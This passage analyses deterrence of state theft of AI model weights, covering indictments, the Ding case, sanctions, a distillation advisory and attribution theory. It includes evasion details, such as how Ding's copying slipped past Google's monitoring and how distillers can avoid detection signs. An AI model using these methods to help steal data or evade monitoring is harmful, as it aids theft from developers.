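A government can threaten to punish thieves without revealing how their victims protect themselves. The threat works if a state believes someone will trace the theft to it and punish it, even if it knows nothing about the victim's decoys or alarms.

In the running example, an attack costs the state $50 million, including the punishment it already expects. If governments add $70 million of expected punishment, the total rises to $120 million and the break-even chance rises to 12%. That is above the state's estimate of 10.5%, so it attacks neither kind of company. Punishment also makes it easier for a company to deter the state, because the state needs less convincing that the company is strong.

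| Total expected cost of an attack | Break-even chance | Confidence in the company's strength that deters the state |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 5% | 79% |
| $85 million | 8.5% | 61% |
| $120 million | 12% | 42% |
| $200 million | 20% | None needed |

Even at $120 million, the state would still attack a company it knew to be weak. If it valued the weights at more than about $1.14 billion, it would also attack a company it knew nothing about.

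To be deterred, a state has to believe that punishment is likely enough and severe enough, and past cases give it reason to doubt both.

### The 2014 charges and the 2015 understanding

In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five officers of a Chinese army hacking unit with breaking into companies including Westinghouse, US Steel and Alcoa. The United States had never before charged another government's hackers with stealing business secrets. None of the five has stood trial, but the FBI put their photographs on wanted posters and the indictment listed their online aliases, so China could see that investigators had traced the attacks to particular people.

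Sixteen months later, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying, so a state that stole model weights for its military could argue that it had kept its word.

In June 2016, the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. This is probably the best evidence that punishment can reduce state theft, but there are several other explanations:

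- FireEye dated the decline from the middle of 2014, more than a year before the understanding. The charges came just before it, but so did changes inside China.
- Xi was reorganizing the army and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit.
- Hackers may have become harder to spot as the work passed from the army to the more careful Ministry of State Security.
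- The United States was preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit, so the threat of sanctions may have mattered more than the charges.

The improvement did not last. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the understanding, and prosecutors charged two men with hacking technology suppliers on behalf of the Ministry of State Security. The episode suggests that China was willing to change its behavior when a summit and a trade relationship were at stake, but it doesn't show that five indictments would have been enough on their own.

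### What happens to hackers after the charges

*Persistent Enforcement* (2020), by Garrett Hinck and Tim Maurer, examines the American cases against state-linked hackers and argues that deterrence is only one purpose of such charges. Indictments also set out detailed evidence of who was responsible, support sanctions and help unite allies. Hinck and Maurer argue that prosecutors should bring cases persistently alongside other measures, and that nobody should expect the charges alone to stop a state.

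In September 2020, the United States charged five Chinese men in connection with the hacking group APT41. The security company Mandiant found that the group broke into the networks of at least six American state governments between May 2021 and February 2022. The charges did not stop the group, though it might have attacked even more without them.

Charges restrict travel, and occasionally an intelligence officer makes a mistake and is arrested. Xu Yanjun of the Ministry of State Security went to Belgium in 2018 to meet an engineer from GE Aviation, which was secretly working with the FBI. Belgian police arrested him, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, but the United States sent him home in a prisoner exchange in November 2024. A state that expects to recover its officers this way has less to fear from their arrest, although the officers still lose years in prison.

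### The case of Linwei Ding

Employees are much easier to arrest. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in California in 2019 and worked on its data centers. The Wire China, which followed his trial, reported that he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes app on his work laptop. He then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google account.

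Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, he transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trade secrets among them described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. The documents did not include model weights.

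While still working for Google, Ding accepted a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. He then founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors that he could copy and improve Google's computing platform. When he traveled to China, his intern swiped his badge at the office to make it look as though he was there.

Google's monitoring caught only a small part of what Ding uploaded. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed 66 uploaded files and interviewed Ding by video while he was in China. He denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Later that month, somebody outside Google told the company about a presentation Ding had given to investors in Beijing. Google searched its logs again, found the other uploads and called the FBI. Agents raided his home on January 6, 2024, the day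 before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. If the tip had come two weeks later, he would probably have been beyond the reach of US law enforcement.

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. By February 2025 they had increased the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and it carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for theft. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty of all 14 counts. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called this the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, and a prosecutor said it sent "a clear message".

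The message became less clear in August, when Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. Ding had finished uploading the files by April 2023, but most of the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that September and October. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria let the theft counts stand. He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

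On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). By October he was appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

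Ding may never have been working for a state, so his case is weak evidence about how courts would treat a real spy, but it does show what prosecutors must prove. An intelligence service can make that harder to prove by approaching an engineer through a private company, keeping its instructions out of writing and waiting until after the theft to reveal who the customer is. An engineer recruited this way might face the lighter charge.

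### Sanctions on the people who benefit

The United States can also impose sanctions on thieves and their backers abroad, whom its courts often cannot reach. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from major thefts of trade secrets. The government first used it in February 2026 to sanction a Russian broker, Operation Zero, and its owner, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

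In October it used the law against five Chinese entities connected to Ding: the investment firm MiraclePlus, three of its affiliates, and Zhisuan. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the entities' shares or bonds (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" (Tang, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

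These sanctions could matter to private investors. The Wire China reports that MiraclePlus normally pays $300,000 for 7% of a startup, and losing access to American money could easily cost it more than one such stake is worth. But prosecutors said that Ding had deceived MiraclePlus, partly by inventing a reference from a Google vice president. Sanctions cannot deter an investor from backing a theft it does not know about, although the prospect of them gives it a reason to check founders more carefully. An intelligence service does not need American shareholders, so this penalty does almost nothing to deter it.

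### Six companies accused of copying answers

In September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (which helps defend civilian networks), publicly accused six Chinese companies of copying American models without breaking in. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

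In distillation, a company sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to respond similarly. The technique is common and often legitimate, but the American developers' terms of use forbid customers to use it this way. According to the agencies, the six companies had made millions of requests since at least late 2024. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among their own developers, used middlemen called "transfer stations" to get around the ban on Chinese customers, and switched to another route when an American developer blocked one.

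This is quite different from stealing weights:

| | Distillation | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| How the copier gets in | Through the service that the developer sells to customers | By hacking the developer or recruiting an insider |
| What the copier gets | Answers, from which it can train a partial imitation | The complete model |
| What the copier still needs | A model of its own and the chips to train it | Chips to run the model |
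| What the developer can do partway through | Close accounts, limit use or change the answers | Little, once the file has left |

A developer sells its model's answers to customers, so it cannot keep all of them behind the barriers that protect the weights. Strong protection for the weights therefore does little against distillation, in which someone trains another model on those answers. A state that can get most of what it wants through distillation may also have less reason to attempt the more difficult theft of the weights.

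The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but they did not accuse it of ordering them. China's foreign ministry dismissed the claims as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Earlier, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, China's commerce ministry had denied that Chinese companies distilled American models, while also arguing that companies in both countries commonly use the technique. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the ministry made both claims in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

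The six companies appear to have faced no sanctions for distillation as of early December, though some already faced other measures. In June the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, which bars it from American military contracts. China responded by restricting exports to American defense companies, according to Michigan Public's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions restricting its exports* (2026).

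That same month, the United States was holding off on adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported that a government committee had approved new listings but the Commerce Department had not published them. A former department official told the Miami Herald that trade policy was overshadowing the use of the list. A state that sees Washington delay penalties to protect trade talks can reasonably expect less punishment.

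The six companies have more to fear from being cut off. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their technical barriers to distillation, and the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the two measures together were delaying new models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Both measures make copying or training harder whether or not anyone proves who did what, so they work mainly by denial.

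The agencies also publicly recommended a hidden defense, which was for American companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers so that the copied data would be less useful. A distiller that reads this advice has to wonder whether any of its data is sound, even if nobody has tampered with it. But the agencies also listed warning signs for developers, such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and a distiller can avoid that sign by increasing each account's use gradually.

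### When better attribution weakens deterrence

Punishment requires attribution, or working out who was responsible. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky showed that better attribution can weaken deterrence. Their model has one defender and several potential attackers. The defender wants to punish only the guilty, but it sees only an imperfect clue about whether an attack has taken place and who was behind it before deciding whom to punish, if anyone.

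In this model, a state that attacks more often becomes the usual suspect, so the others come under less suspicion and attack more too. For example, if everyone assumes that China is behind any theft from an AI company, another country's spies can expect China to take the blame.

Better attribution can backfire when it makes the defender certain about some attacks but less sure about the rest. Suppose 100 attacks look like the work of one state, which carried out 80 of them, and the defender punishes that state whenever it is at least 75% sure. The defender is 80% sure about each attack, so it punishes the state for all 100. A new forensic method then lets the defender prove the state's guilt in 40 cases. The state also carried out 40 of the other 60, so the defender is now only 67% sure about each of those and does nothing. The state's chance of being punished for an attack it carried out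 has fallen from 100% to 50%.

In the running example, this would halve the extra $70 million of expected punishment. The total cost of an attack would drop from $120 million to $85 million, and the break-even chance of success from 12% to 8.5%. The state still puts its chance of success at 10.5%, so the improvement in investigators' work would lead it to start attacking again.

Detecting more attacks can also backfire if the culprits are difficult to identify. Suppose the government adds new sensors instead of the forensic method, and they reveal another 50 attacks that look the same as the first 100. If the suspected state carried out only 25 of the new attacks, it is responsible for 105 of the 150, or 70%. That is below the government's threshold, so the government punishes nobody.

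These examples hold the number of attacks fixed, but in the full model attackers and defender adjust to each other. Baliga and colleagues find that some improvements always help, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks without making the culprits harder to identify. A defender also does better if it can commit in advance to a punishment policy. In the example, a government that had promised to act whenever an attack looked like that state's work would keep the full deterrent effect, but it would also punish the state for 20 attacks by others. Few governments would make that promise about a nuclear power, and Ding's case shows that courts demand much more certainty.

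### What a prosecution gives away

The threat of prison may still deter insiders, whose help a state often needs. In October 2026, a court ordered that a former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room be held in custody. Prosecutors cited the engineer's "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. Those ties do not show that the engineer was working for the Saudi government, but the case reminds other employees that they can be arrested.

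Suppose an engineer would want $20 million to accept several years in prison and sees a 25% chance of going there. The threat of prison adds $5 million to the bribe a state has to offer, far less than the $70 million that would be enough by itself to deter the state. But many employees would refuse any bribe that might land them in prison. If this halved the state's chance of finding a recruit, and the operation couldn't succeed without one, its estimated chance of success would fall from 10.5% to 5.25%. The larger bribe would raise the break-even chance to 5.5%, so the state would barely be deterred. Ding's sentence of less than a year makes this threat look weaker than the maximum penalties suggest.

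Other attackers also learn from a prosecution for theft that someone got through. In the running example, a state that learns of one successful attack on a company it knew nothing about should raise its estimated chance of success from 10.5% to 19.1%. Deterring it would then take a total expected cost of more than $191 million, unless the company could show that it had fixed the weakness. Charging people for failed attempts would avoid this problem. It would also strengthen the threat, because a state that expects punishment only when it succeeds will discount the penalty by its chance of failing. If the state in the example faced $50 million in other costs and no punishment for failure, deterring it would take a penalty of about $524 million for a successful theft, even at the original 10.5% chance of success. Because failed attempts cost state hackers so little, prosecutors would have to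 bring many of these cases, and companies would have to disclose many attempts.

Trials can reveal how a company watches its staff. At Ding's trial, Google's security team explained why its software had missed him. He had copied text into a notes application, which removed details the software used to recognize confidential documents, such as the author's name and the original folder. The Wire China also reported the names of two of Google's monitoring systems and roughly how much activity they record each day. Google may well have closed this gap before the trial, but other companies that use similar software may not have. The same testimony could discourage some insiders, because it showed that once someone knew to look, they could use Google's logs to reconstruct what Ding had copied and even see him deleting the files.

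Charges against officers abroad reveal less about investigators' methods, because without an arrest there is no trial. American prosecutors have never had to explain in court how they identified the five Chinese officers they charged in 2014, and no defense lawyer has been able to test their evidence.
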